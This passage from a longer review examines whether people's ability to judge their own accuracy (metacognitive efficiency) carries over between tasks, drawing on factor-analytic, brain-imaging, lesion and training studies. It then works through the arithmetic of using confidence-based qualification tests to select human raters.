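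People's M-ratios correlated across these sources of information, but not between judgments of the arm and judgments of the ball. Arbuzova and colleagues had not expected this. The usual way of sorting tasks groups two judgments about one's own throw together and separates them from a judgment based on vision alone. Under the cue account, the aspect of the throw being judged matters more, because the cues that show whether a person has the ball's path right may not show whether she has her arm's position right. *Metacognition of Direct and Indirect Parameters of Movement* (2020), the preprint of the study, describes it as an open question which features of two tasks predict that people's scores on them will correlate.

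### Confidence as a trait

If a person's confidence draws on a general opinion of her own ability, it should be similar in tasks that have little in common. Lazar Stankov and Sabina Kleitman are closely associated with the idea that confidence is a lasting trait that shows in people's ratings across many different tests. Chen and colleagues review work on this idea. In one study, both task performance and people's beliefs about how well they reason predicted a broad self-confidence factor (a single underlying quantity that explains why several scores rise and fall together). In school-aged children, academic self-efficacy and beliefs about one's own memory and reasoning also formed a common factor. The trait therefore seems to consist partly of what people think of themselves, which may not be accurate.

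Confidence also varies with mental health. In the first of two studies by Benwell and colleagues, which had 344 participants, people with more symptoms of anxiety and depression were less confident about the dots but no less accurate. People with more compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts were more confident and less accurate. The second study found the same relationships for both the dots and the country populations.

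The trait has limits, because confidence is much less similar across distant tasks than across close ones. Sachdeva and Gilbert's participants did two visual tasks and a memory task, in which they dragged numbered circles off the screen and had to remember to move certain ones to a particular side. Before the main trials, they forecast what percentage of those circles they would place correctly. Confidence in the visual tasks correlated with this forecast at only 0.25. A single forecast is a noisy measure, though, and this one correlated at just 0.36 with a second forecast made at the end. If its reliability is 0.36, a noise-free forecast would correlate with visual confidence at about 0.42 (0.25 divided by √0.36), still about half of 0.82.

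In *Domain-specific updating of metacognitive self-beliefs*, participants thought less of their abilities in every domain after finishing the tasks than before. Each opinion changed separately, according to how the person had done in that domain, which the researchers describe as a shift from a general opinion of oneself to more specific ones.

If that is right, a qualification task also teaches a candidate how good she is at the material it tests, and her confidence in that material should become more informative. She has learned nothing about material she has not yet tried, so her confidence there will rest for longer on her general opinion of her own ability. No one has yet tested whether practice on one subject makes a rater's confidence informative in that subject but not in others.

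### Selecting a style by mistake

A rater's confidence level and the weight the rater gives to experience are both matters of style. They carry over between tasks better than metacognitive efficiency does, so a screening score that includes them will appear to transfer well.

Some obvious screening scores depend on the weight a candidate gives to experience when reporting confidence. A screener might subtract a candidate's average confidence on wrong answers from her average confidence on right ones and prefer candidates with a large gap. Suppose that Dora's and Emil's experience each averages 1.5 on items they get right and 0 on items they get wrong. Dora's gap is 1.2 because her weight is 0.80, and Emil's is 0.3 because his weight is 0.20. Dora scores four times as high, although the two know equally well which of their answers are shaky. The weight correlates between tasks, so Dora would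 probably have the larger gap on the target task as well, and the screener would take this as confirmation that the score works.

The same thing happens when style makes up only part of a score. Imagine a score in which half the variance comes from confidence level and half from efficiency, with the two unrelated to each other. Using the correlations from Hu's third experiment, the score would correlate between tasks at

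0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.44

Confidence level accounts for about 84% of this correlation, so it is weaker evidence that self-monitoring transfers than it appears. Even if only a quarter of the score's variance came from confidence level, the score would correlate at 0.29, and confidence level would account for more than 60% of that correlation.

The M-ratio should protect a screener from this, since it is designed to exclude confidence level and does so fairly well. Sachdeva and Gilbert found that people who were more confident in the grid-counting task had slightly lower M-ratios there (−0.17). They mention the concern that such a dependence could make efficiency look general when only confidence level is. In their data, even an equally strong dependence in the contrast task would add only about 0.17 × 0.17 × 0.82, or 0.02, to the correlation of 0.27 between M-ratios.

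*Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence* reports a stronger link between confidence bias and measured metacognitive ability. The two correlated at 0.31 in a general-knowledge task and at −0.11 in a recognition task. Metacognitive ability correlated between the tasks at 0.40 (0.20 to 0.60), higher than any of Hu's figures for the M-ratio. Because the correlations with confidence bias have opposite signs, a bias that is stable between tasks would, if anything, have lowered the correlation between tasks. The result is therefore evidence for some real transfer between knowledge and recognition, and a reason not to treat Hu's low figures as conclusive.

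Besides wasting a test, choosing people with high average confidence would favour the more confident and less accurate group in Benwell's data, and would turn away anxious candidates whose answers are as good as anyone's. It would also favour people who ask for less help. In Sachdeva and Gilbert's memory task, participants could earn ten points for each circle they remembered unaided, or use reminders for fewer points. Those who had been more confident in the visual tasks had to be offered more points per circle before they chose reminders (r = 0.30).

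Part of that reluctance was justified, because the confident participants also remembered somewhat more without help (0.26), even though the staircase kept everyone's visual accuracy about the same. Sachdeva and Gilbert conclude that confidence level is not a pure measure of bias. People who do well at most things have some reason to expect to do well at the next one, so their confidence gives a little information about their general ability, but it does not identify the particular answers that a second person should check. For that, a screener needs to calculate confidence level and M-ratio separately on the qualification items and on some target items whose answers she knows. If only the confidence level matches, her test has found people who use the scale consistently.

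## One ability or several: factor models, brain studies and training

A correlation between two tasks cannot show why the scores go together. People who monitor themselves well on dots may also do well on trivia because one ability covers all tasks, or because dots and trivia share something that a word list lacks. With more tasks, the pattern of correlations helps separate these explanations. Researchers have also studied brain activity while people judge their own answers, and whether training people's confidence judgments on one task improves them on another.

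### From pairs of tasks to factors

A *confirmatory factor analysis* tests an explanation of a whole table of correlations. The analyst specifies in advance which unobserved quantities, called *factors*, influence which scores. A program then finds the strengths of influence that best reproduce the correlations in the data, and measures how much the reproduced correlations still differ from the observed ones.

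The simplest model assumes that a single factor, a general ability to monitor oneself, influences every score. Each task has a *loading*, which is the correlation between its score and the factor, and the correlation between two tasks is the product of their loadings. Tasks with loadings of 0.7 and 0.5 would correlate at 0.35.

That rule limits what the table can look like. There are three ways to divide four tasks into two pairs. If a single factor explains everything, multiplying the correlation in one pair by the correlation in the other gives the same answer for all three divisions, because each product contains all four loadings once. Here are the products for the latent correlations from the Grenoble study:

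| How the tasks are paired | Product of the two correlations |
|---|---|
| Dots with general knowledge, word pairs with letters–numbers | 0.69 × 0.44 = 0.30 |
| Dots with letters–numbers, word pairs with general knowledge | 0.65 × 0.41 = 0.27 |
| Dots with word pairs, general knowledge with letters–numbers | 0.28 × 0.41 = 0.11 |

The last product is less than half the size of the others, so a single factor fits these estimates badly. But the estimates are imprecise. The last product would also be 0.27 if the true correlations were 0.50 between dots and word pairs and 0.54 between general knowledge and letters–numbers, and both values lie inside the intervals for those estimates. Four tasks and 181 people are too few to rule out a single ability.

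A rival model has two factors, one for perceptual tasks and one for cognitive tasks such as memory and knowledge. It adds one parameter to the single-factor model, the correlation between the two factors. If that correlation is 1, the two models are equivalent. If it is 0, people have two unrelated abilities, and if it is in between, the abilities are separate but have something in common. The table shows what each version predicts if every loading is 0.6.

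| Model | Correlation between the factors | Two perceptual tasks | One perceptual and one cognitive task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general ability | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Two separate abilities | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Two abilities with a weak link | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

Researchers often describe the third model as two specific factors with a weaker general factor above them. With only two specific factors, they cannot tell from the data how strongly each depends on the general one. The two correlate at about 0.30 if both load 0.55 on the general factor, but also if one loads 0.90 and the other 0.33. Researchers need a third group of tasks to distinguish these cases.

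A low factor loading can mean that the task depends on an ability specific to it, or only that its score is noisy, because the model puts both into the part of the score that the factors do not explain. A score with a reliability of 0.30 cannot have a loading above 0.55, however general the ability it measures. Separating the two causes requires at least two scores per task, for example from odd and even trials.

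Anything that makes people's scores rise and fall together, including alertness on the day of testing, will appear as a common factor, and the model does not identify the cause. Rahnev found the M-ratio much less reliable between days than within one, so a general factor from a single session probably includes some of that day's state. Mazancieux and colleagues describe this spurious generality in their review of perception and memory, and a well-fitting model cannot rule it out.

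### Ten tasks from Denmark and Poland

Mazancieux, Hat and colleagues carried out the most extensive factor analysis of whether metacognition is one ability or several in *Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities* (2026). They argue that earlier researchers relied on correlations across a few tasks and did not consider more complex models of generality. They analysed ten tasks from three studies in Denmark and Poland, with between 253 and 547 adult participants. Ten tasks make 45 pairs, enough to put several tasks in each group and test whether tasks in the same group correlate with each other.

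They found a "fixed pattern" of correlations between tasks, for both confidence level and efficiency. As in the Grenoble study, hierarchical estimation gave higher correlations for efficiency than separate M-ratios did. The factor analyses supported weak generality, with one module for perceptual tasks and another for cognitive tasks.

The large samples make this result more convincing than most in the field. With 253 people, a correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.12, compared with ±0.28 for the 52 people in Baird's experiment on vision and memory. Even so, if the modules were as weakly linked as in the example above, a single pair of tasks from different modules would correlate at only 0.11, which is within the margin of error of zero. A factor model can detect such a link because it combines evidence from all the pairs of tasks that span two modules.

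Two modules would also explain why Rouault and colleagues found a much higher correlation between perceptual tasks than between perception and memory. The Grenoble results fit less well. Dots were the only perceptual task there, so they should have correlated least with the other tasks, but the two highest latent correlations both involved dots. The researchers suggested that people's sense of how hard each item is links dots to general knowledge. If so, how tasks group together may depend more on the available cues than on whether a task is perceptual.

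The low correlation that Lund and colleagues found between nutrition and economics is also hard to reconcile with a cognitive module, although a module could still exist if those two tasks have low loadings on it. A low loading is a problem for screening whatever its cause, because a good score in that subject is weak evidence about the rest of the module.

Factor models also have the weaknesses of the correlations they are built from, including sensitivity to extreme M-ratios. Rank correlations reduce this problem, and Lehmann, Hagen and Ettinger used them as one of the checks on their comparison of generality with specificity in *Unity and Diversity of Metacognition*.

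Within one domain, the evidence for a single factor is better. Van Loon, Orth and Roebers (2024), in *The structure of metacognition in middle childhood*, fitted factor models to data from 325 children. The children's monitoring of their memory and the control they based on it belonged to one factor, while their memory performance belonged to another. This supports treating self-monitoring as distinct from task performance, but all the tasks concerned memory, so the result does not settle whether self-monitoring ability transfers between domains.

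### Shared and separate signals in the brain

If one mechanism monitors every kind of judgment, the same brain activity should accompany confidence in different tasks. Morales, Lau and Fleming tested this in *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*. They used functional MRI to measure brain activity in 30 people, and analysed 24 after excluding those who moved too much or missed too many trials.

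The participants did 432 forced-choice trials. In the perceptual task, they picked the brighter of two stimuli, and in the memory task, they picked the one they had just studied. Both tasks used words and abstract shapes, and average accuracy was almost equal (77% and 78%). Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 4 in half the trials and pressed whichever number the computer highlighted in the other half. Comparing the two kinds of trial separates the brain activity involved in judging confidence from that involved in reading a scale and pressing a button.

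Rating confidence raised activity in the anterior cingulate, on the brain's midline, and in the right insula during both the memory and perception tasks. Some regions, including the left hippocampus and the precuneus, at the back of the midline, responded more to confidence judgments about memory than about perception.

Two tasks can produce the same average activity in a brain region but different fine patterns within it. Morales and colleagues therefore trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort patterns, to tell high from low confidence in one task and tested it on the other. The classifier could predict confidence across tasks from patterns in a widespread network along the frontal and posterior midline. With patterns from the anterior prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, it could predict confidence only in the task it was trained on.

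The researchers suggest that people need both kinds of signal. To choose between two quite different tasks, a person needs a measure of confidence that applies to both, a "common currency". To decide which strategy to abandon, the person also needs to know which one is in doubt.

These results are hard to reconcile with either view in its pure form. They provide little evidence about whether people who monitor themselves well in one domain also do so in another, because a brain signal can be common to everyone without being equally accurate across each person's tasks. In the same 24 people, separately estimated efficiencies in perception and memory correlated at −0.08, and a hierarchical model gave a latent correlation of 0.21 with an interval from −0.36 to 0.83. Each person rated confidence in only about 108 trials per domain, so the interval is wide enough to allow almost any degree of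 shared ability.

The location of brain activity also may not reveal how the mind computes confidence. Mazancieux and colleagues point out in their review that several task-specific regions could carry out the same computation, so monitoring might follow one general procedure in different parts of the brain. They found no evidence for a strong form of generality in either behavioural or modelling work on perception and memory.

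### Damage to the front of the brain

Brain scans show which regions are active during a judgment but cannot show that the judgment depends on them. Studies of people with brain damage test this more directly. If a single mechanism monitors perception and memory, damage to it should impair the monitoring of both.

Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, tested seven people with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, 11 with damage to the temporal lobe and 19 healthy people. The patients had surgery for tumours or epilepsy at least six months before the study. Everyone did 200 forced-choice trials with dots and 200 with studied words, and rated their confidence on a sliding scale from 1 to 6.

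| Group | Perception: right answers | Perception: M-ratio | Memory: M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior prefrontal damage | 66% | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Temporal lobe damage | 66% | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Healthy | 65% | 0.88 | 1.09 |

The people with prefrontal damage saw the dots as well as everyone else and were about as confident, but their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much less well. In the memory task, their confidence did this about as well as the healthy group's. The difference between the groups therefore depended on the domain (p = 0.01). Adjusting for IQ, sex and lesion size did not change this.

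With seven patients, a few unusual scores could change the result. The dot task was also hard enough to make the M-ratio unstable, because 65% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 0.8, below Rahnev's recommended minimum of 1.

Fleming and colleagues also discuss a gap in the logic. One mechanism could serve both tasks, with the perceptual task demanding more of it. Partial damage would then impair metacognition for perception and leave it intact for memory. This explanation is plausible because M-ratios were lower for perception than for memory, both in the healthy participants and in the people Morales scanned. Ruling it out would take a *double dissociation*, in which a second group of patients shows the opposite impairment. The temporal-lobe group did not provide one, because its efficiency was close to normal in both tasks.

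Animal research also suggests that the front of the brain helps monitor memory, and not only perception. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, found that monkeys' ability to monitor their own memory depends on a part of the prefrontal cortex above and behind the region in Fleming's study. They cite two other experiments that linked the dorsal and anterior prefrontal cortex to memory monitoring. Monitoring perception and monitoring memory may therefore rely on neighbouring parts of the prefrontal cortex, which a large lesion could easily damage together.

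If the dissociation is real, it rules out the strongest general view, that every part of self-monitoring serves every domain. It does not rule out a weak shared component, because people with a damaged perceptual module might still use that component on both tasks. Lesions also cannot show how far differences in metacognitive ability between healthy people carry over from one domain to another.

### Training confidence on one task

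Experimenters can also train people's self-monitoring on one task and see whether it improves on another. If both tasks rely on one ability, the gain should transfer. Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019) reported this transfer in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*.

The final analysis included 61 people recruited through Mechanical Turk for ten sessions over several weeks. In the first and last sessions, participants did four tasks of 108 trials each: two required judging which of two words or two shapes was brighter, and two tested memory for words or shapes. In the eight sessions between, each person practised only the brightness task, with either words or shapes, for 270 trials per session. A staircase procedure held accuracy near 75% on every task except memory for words.

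Every 27 trials, participants received points. The 32 people in the control group earned points for the difficulty they had reached on the brightness task. The 29 in the training group earned them for how well their confidence matched their accuracy. The rule first converts a rating from 1 to 4 into a probability of being right, 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Each trial then scores

1 − (outcome − probability)²

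where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who is right and gives a rating of 4 scores 1, as does someone who is wrong and gives a rating of 1.

Calibration, measured by the same rule, improved in the training group after training and fell slightly in the control group. The improvement was about as large in memory as in perception, and a Bayesian comparison favoured equal gains by about ten to one. Efficiency also rose in the training group relative to the control group (p = 0.01).

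The evidence for transfer concerns the calibration score, which, like Dentakos's index, depends heavily on confidence level. Someone who gets 75% of answers right and gives them all the same rating averages 0.64 points if that rating is 2 and 0.81 if it is 3. If she switched from 2 to 3, she would probably keep doing so in the memory task, and her calibration would appear to transfer.

Carpenter and colleagues examined confidence level and efficiency separately and found equivocal evidence on whether the gain in either extended to memory. They note that memory efficiency was already high before training, which left little room to improve. If training had strengthened a single resource, people who improved more on perception should also have tended to improve more on memory, but they did not. With 29 people, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation between the gains.

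### Rewards and a changing scale

Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, identified two features of the design that could have raised efficiency without training. Participants earned no points in the first session but did in the next eight, and other researchers have found that rewards make people more confident whether or not they perform better. The meaning of the confidence scale also changed. Someone guessing in a forced choice has a 50% chance of being right, so a rating of 1, "very low confidence", should mean 50%, but under the scoring rule in the training sessions it meant certainty of being wrong.

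The table shows which rating earns the most points on average under the original rule and under the rule Rouy and colleagues later used, in which the four ratings stand for 50%, 67%, 83% and 100%.

| Real chance of being right | Best rating, original rule | Best rating, Rouy's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 or 3 | 1 |
| 60% | 3 | 2 |
| 80% | 3 | 3 |
| 95% | 4 | 4 |

People in the original training group therefore had reason to stop using the lower half of the scale, which left them with mostly two ratings. Rouy and colleagues suggest that two ratings are easier to use consistently than four. More consistent ratings could raise the M-ratio even if a person's sense of which answers are right stays the same.

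Carpenter and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They simulated people who raised all their ratings, and found that calibration improved but efficiency fell, the opposite of the change in the real participants. The simulation rules out a uniform increase in confidence as the explanation. It does not rule out the effects of a scale that has shrunk to two steps, or of a reward that makes people take the ratings more seriously.

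Rouy and colleagues then reanalysed the original data from Carpenter's team. Efficiency had risen between the first session and the second, but from the second session onwards the training group did not improve significantly more than the control group. Average confidence jumped between the last five trials of the first session and the first five of the second, before participants had received any points in the main task. Rapid learning during the second session could account for some of the gain in efficiency, but the remaining seven sessions seem to have added little.

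They also ran a preregistered replication, with points in all ten sessions and a consistent scale. They planned to keep recruiting until the evidence favoured one hypothesis by at least five to one, and reached that threshold at the first check, with 18 participants. The data favoured the hypothesis of no improvement in efficiency by about six to one.

This replication also has weaknesses. It had no new control group, so Rouy and colleagues compared their participants with Carpenter's controls, who had done the first and last sessions without points. They excluded most of the 69 people who started, many for technical reasons. In Carpenter's training group, the gain in efficiency was about half a standard deviation of the individual changes, and a simple before-and-after test with 18 people would detect a gain of that size only about half the time. Participants also tended to start with higher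 efficiency than those in the original study, so they may have had less room to improve.

The replication makes Carpenter's gain in efficiency doubtful, but it does not prove that efficiency cannot be trained. Fleming, one of Carpenter's co-authors, supplied materials for the replication and commented on a draft. Rouy and colleagues confirmed the reported results when they repeated the analysis, so the disagreement is about what caused the original gain. They accept that adjusting confidence overall can be useful, for example when people make decisions together, but say this differs from monitoring individual answers better.

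Other attempts at training have also had mixed results. Haddara and Rahnev (2022) ran two experiments with 518 people in total and told about half of them after every perceptual trial whether they were right. Even after seven days, this feedback had not improved metacognitive sensitivity, though it did affect how people responded. Carpenter's feedback was about people's confidence rather than their answers, so the two findings can both be true. Rouy and colleagues cite an experiment in which two weeks of meditation improved people's monitoring of their memory. That paper's title calls the improvement "domain-specific".

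A reliable gain in efficiency that transferred to an untrained domain would be strong evidence for a shared component, because an experimenter would have caused the change in both tasks. A failure to train efficiency would be much less informative about generality, because people might have a single, general self-monitoring ability that feedback does not improve. Telling these possibilities apart would take two randomised groups who use the same scale and earn rewards throughout, with several hundred trials per domain before and after training.

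## What a given correlation buys when raters are selected

No training method has reliably improved people's metacognitive efficiency, so an organisation that wants raters who monitor themselves well has to find them among its applicants. Suppose 100 people apply to check written claims. Each answers 40 qualification items and rates their confidence in every answer, and the organisation keeps the 20 with the highest M-ratios. It hopes they will be more metacognitively efficient on the target task than the average applicant.

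### From a correlation to a gain

The size of the gain depends partly on the latent correlation between efficiency on the qualification items and efficiency on the target task. The main example assumes 0.40, close to the middle of the Grenoble estimates. It also assumes a reliability of 0.30, which is what those results imply for a test of forty items. The attenuation formula then gives the correlation between the qualification score and true efficiency on the target task:

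usable correlation = latent correlation × √reliability = 0.40 × √0.30 = 0.22

The next step is to find how far above average the test scores of the people kept are. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top 20% begins 0.84 standard deviations above the average. The mean score of everyone beyond that point is the height of the curve there divided by the share kept, 0.280 / 0.20, or 1.40. Each standard deviation in the test score predicts 0.22 standard deviations of true efficiency, so

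expected gain = usable correlation × mean standard score of those kept = 0.22 × 1.40 = 0.31

The 20 people kept, then, will on average be 0.31 standard deviations above the average applicant in true efficiency on the target task. *Continuous and monetary utility*, a guide to software for evaluating hiring tests, credits this method to Naylor and Shine (1965). In its example, a test with a correlation of 0.35 yields a gain of 0.49 standard deviations when an employer keeps the top 20%.

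If the organisation knew everyone's true efficiency on the target task, it could pick the best 20 and gain 1.40. The test delivers 22% of that gain, the same number as the usable correlation. *A New Coefficient* (Brogden, 1949) defines the efficiency of a selection test as this share, which describes how much selection raises the average of a group. The share of variance explained is only about 5% (0.22 squared) because it describes how weakly the score predicts one candidate's efficiency.

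To see what a longer test would buy, one needs the Spearman–Brown formula, where k is how many times longer the new test is:

new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Four times as many items would raise the reliability from 0.30 to 1.2 / 1.9, or 0.63. The table shows the same calculation for this longer test and for a perfectly reliable one, and then for a latent correlation of 0.20.

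| Test | Reliability | Usable r (latent 0.40) | Gain (latent 0.40) | Usable r (latent 0.20) | Gain (latent 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 items | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 160 items | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Perfect test | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

The latent correlation limits the gain, however many items the test has. With a latent correlation of 0.40, the gain cannot exceed 0.56, and 160 items already reach about 80% of that. The gain is proportional to the latent correlation but only to the square root of the reliability, so halving the correlation reduces the gain more than halving the reliability does. Forty items on material with a latent correlation of 0.40 give a larger gain (0.31) than a perfectly reliable test on material with a latent correlation of 0.20 (0.28).

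This suggests that an organisation should first look for qualification items whose efficiency scores correlate with those on the target task, and only then consider the test's length. It's hard to tell in advance which items those are. Lund's two trivia tasks looked alike but had the lowest correlation in the study. The correlation estimates are also imprecise. Mazancieux and colleagues found an interval of 0.14 to 0.66 for word pairs and general knowledge, which would put the gain from a forty-item test anywhere between 0.11 and 0.51.

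### Longer tests, more applicants or easier items

Instead of lengthening the test, the organisation could recruit more applicants and accept a smaller share of them. If 400 people apply for the 20 places, it keeps the top 5%, whose mean score is 2.06 standard deviations above average, and the gain is 0.22 × 2.06, or 0.45. Giving 160 items to 100 people yields the same gain. Both plans use 16,000 test answers, so by this calculation they are equally good.

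The longer test will probably do worse than the formula predicts, because a longer session does not average out the candidate's tiredness or mood that day. Rahnev measured a test–retest reliability of 0.42 with 400 trials, whereas the formula predicts 0.54 from his 100-trial result. Quadrupling the test therefore raised the gain by about 35% instead of the predicted 54%.

Choosing items of the right difficulty makes a test more reliable without making it longer. In simulations by Guggenmos, with 400 to 600 trials per person, the M-ratio had a reliability of about 0.4 when people got 60% of answers right and about 0.8 when they got 80% right. Doubling the reliability would multiply the gain from selection by about 1.41, nearly as much as making the test four times as long. Guggenmos recommends a difficulty at which people get about 80% right.

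### The chance of picking the right person

A gain of 0.31 standard deviations is an average over the people kept, and any one of them may be a poor choice. Suppose a candidate scores in the top half on one task. If both measures follow bell curves, the chance that she is also in the top half on another is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation between the two measures and the arcsine is in radians. The chance is 50% when r is 0, 56% when it is 0.2 and 63% when it is 0.4. With the forty-item test in the main example, it is 57%, and a perfect test would raise it only to 63%.

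The organisation might check its test by giving everyone a second forty-item test on the target material. Because both scores are noisy, the expected correlation between them would be only 0.12, and 54% of the top half on one test would be in the top half on the other. These results would make the first test look useless.

The top 20% do a little better than the top half. About 62% of them should have above-average efficiency on the target task, which is 12 or 13 of the 20 people kept, compared with 10 if the organisation had chosen at random.

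### Applicants who have already passed a screen

Researchers estimate correlations among volunteers, but the people who reach a qualification task may have passed an earlier screen, so they may differ less from one another. This *range restriction* lowers the correlation within the group even though the underlying relationship hasn't changed. Suppose an earlier test of the same ability has left applicants whose scores are only 71% as spread out as in the full pool. The usable correlation then falls from 0.22 to about 0.16, and selecting the top 20% raises efficiency by 0.22 standard deviations of the full pool instead of 0.31.

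The same arithmetic works in reverse. In an example from *Continuous and monetary utility*, a correlation of 0.25 among people already selected becomes 0.34 in a full pool whose scores are 1.4 times as spread out. Hiring researchers disagree about whether to make this correction. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that earlier reviews systematically overcorrected. In a later reply to critics, *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, they support correcting when the necessary information about applicants exists. They add that in many situations selection narrows the spread of scores only slightly, so skipping the correction only modestly understates how well a test works.

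The effect is probably small for M-ratios too, unless the earlier screen measured something similar. An earlier accuracy test would narrow the spread of accuracy among applicants but leave their M-ratios nearly as varied, since the M-ratio depends only weakly on d′.

An organisation can avoid the problem by letting some people through regardless of their scores. The US Army did this in the 1940s with a battery of 20 psychological tests, according to the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP). In one study, the Army sent 1,143 enlistees to pilot training whatever their scores. A rating organisation could likewise hire a random subset of applicants and compare their later work with their qualification scores.

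### What a gain is worth in errors

Most organisations care more about mistakes than about standard deviations of efficiency, and converting the gain into mistakes requires an estimate of how much people differ. On the standard visual task in *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias*, M-ratios averaged 0.77 with a standard deviation of 0.38. Part of that spread is noise, but if 30% of the variance reflects real differences, the standard deviation of true efficiency is 0.38 × √0.30, or 0.21. A gain of 0.31 standard deviations then raises the average M-ratio by 0.06, from 0.77 to 0.83.

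Suppose raters get 75% of answers right and mark 56% of those right answers "sure", as Ana does. Average applicants, with an M-ratio of 0.77, mark 31% of their wrong answers "sure", and the people selected, with an M-ratio of 0.83, mark 29%. The organisation accepts the sure answers and sends the rest, about half, to a second person. If the second person corrects every error they see, the only mistakes left are the wrong answers marked "sure". There are 78 of these per 1,000 answers from average applicants and 73 per 1,000 from the people selected.

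Selection therefore removes about five errors per 1,000 answers. To keep one rater, the organisation has to test five applicants, which takes 200 test answers. If that rater later does 10,000 items, selection prevents about 50 errors. That could be worthwhile when errors are expensive and raters stay for a long time, and wasteful for a short project.

The figure of 73 depends heavily on how much people really differ, and would become 69 if the whole spread of 0.38 were real. M-ratios varied even more in the same paper's 40-trial confidence game (standard deviation 0.54, mean 0.97), but more of that spread is probably noise.

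### What the score adds to accuracy

The organisation can also calculate each applicant's accuracy from the same forty answers. Selecting on accuracy helps because more accurate raters make fewer errors and are sure of a smaller share of those errors. The share is smaller because sensitivity rises with d′ when the M-ratio stays the same.

To compare the two scores fairly, suppose the latent correlation between d′ on the qualification items and d′ on the target task is also 0.40. The Grenoble students' d′ on general knowledge had a standard deviation of 0.60. The split-half reliability of d′ in Rahnev's analysis was 0.69 with 50 trials, which scales down to about 0.64 with 40. True d′ then has a standard deviation of 0.60 × √0.64, or 0.48. Keeping the top 20% of raters on d′ raises average d′ on the target task by 0.40 × √0.64 × 1.40 × 0.48, or 0.21, which takes the average rater from 75%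 to 78% correct.

| Whom the organisation keeps | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Wrong answers it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 applicants at random | 250 | 78 |
| Top 20 on M-ratio, 40 items | 250 | 73 |
| Top 20 on M-ratio, 160 items | 250 | 71 |
| Top 20 on M-ratio, perfect test | 250 | 69 |
| Top 20 on d′, 40 items | 217 | 60 |
| Top 20 on d′, 160 items | 212 | 57 |

Under these assumptions, selecting raters by their accuracy on forty items works better than selecting them by a perfect measure of metacognitive efficiency (M-ratio). If no second person checked the doubtful answers, selecting on M-ratio would not help at all, because all 250 wrong answers would go through however well the rater could identify them. Selecting on accuracy would still reduce the number to 217.

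The organisation can also combine the scores. *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation*, a guide to hiring with several tests, applies the same gain formula to a weighted total, using the correlation between that total and later performance. When two scores are unrelated and the organisation weights them optimally, the combined gain is the square root of the sum of their squared separate gains. Selecting on d′ reduces errors by 18 per 1,000 and selecting on the M-ratio reduces them by 5, so using both reduces them by √(18² + 5²), or about 19. Adding the M-ratio to a forty-item accuracy test therefore reduces the accepted errors from 60 to 59.

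The value of a new test usually shrinks in this way when it is compared with what the organisation already does. *Continuous and monetary utility* gives the example of a hiring test whose correlation with job performance is 0.35. The test is worth about $7.3 million to the employer compared with choosing at random, but only about $3.1 million, or 58% less, compared with an existing procedure whose correlation is 0.20. The problem is larger for confidence ratings, because the same items already provide an accuracy score, which is stronger than the confidence score.

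The assumption that accuracy carries over between tasks as well as efficiency does may be too generous, at least for tasks as different as word pairs and dots. In the Grenoble data, d′ on one task correlated with d′ on another at 0.14 on average, and separately estimated M-ratios correlated at 0.15. But forty trials measure d′ much more reliably than M-ratio. Dividing by the reliability of 0.64 gives a latent correlation of only about 0.22 for d′, whereas the latent correlations for efficiency average 0.48.

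Although the latent correlation is lower for accuracy (0.22) than for efficiency (0.40), selecting on d′ would leave 67 accepted errors, compared with 73 from selecting on the M-ratio. People differ more in accuracy than in efficiency, and accuracy has a larger effect on the result. A qualification task on the same subject as the target task should also predict accuracy better than a dot task predicts accuracy on trivia.

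Testing time is therefore usually better spent on accuracy. The difference in reliability is even larger between days. In Rahnev's data, d′ had a test–retest reliability of roughly 0.5 with 50 trials, while the M-ratio reached 0.42 with 400. Confidence ratings also take time that could go to more questions. In the worked example, if rating an answer takes about a third as long as giving it, the organisation could ask 53 questions without ratings in the time it needs for 40 with them. Selecting on accuracy alone would then work as well as selecting on both scores. If ratings take less time than that, they are worth collecting.

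Metacognitive efficiency becomes more useful when applicants hardly differ in accuracy, for example because an earlier screen removed the weak ones or because the target task is equally hard for everybody. The organisation would then have little to select on except how well people know which of their answers are wrong.

### When scores are not normal and relations are not straight

The gain formula assumes that test scores follow a bell curve and that expected efficiency on the target task rises linearly with the score. M-ratios from short tests fit both assumptions poorly. Guggenmos found that in studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, 10% of M-ratios were above 1.5, which he considers unrealistic. In a rater pool with the same distribution, half of the top 20% and all of the top 5% would have such scores.

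A small d′ or very few errors can produce very high efficiency scores, so the line relating scores to true efficiency probably flattens at the top. If it does, selecting a smaller fraction of raters improves true efficiency less than the formula predicts. This is a reason to give 160 items to 100 people rather than 40 items to 400, despite the shared effect of tiredness in a long session.

Guggenmos tried capping M-ratios at 0 and 1.6. At low trial numbers, this brought people's scores on the two halves of their data slightly closer together, but the correlation between the halves barely changed. Capping also gives everyone at the limit the same score, so the organisation would need another way to choose among them, most obviously accuracy.

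Brogden offers a way to measure the gain without either assumption. The organisation lets a trial group do the target work and calculates

S = (mean performance of those the test would keep − mean of everyone) / (mean performance of the best performers, same number − mean of everyone)

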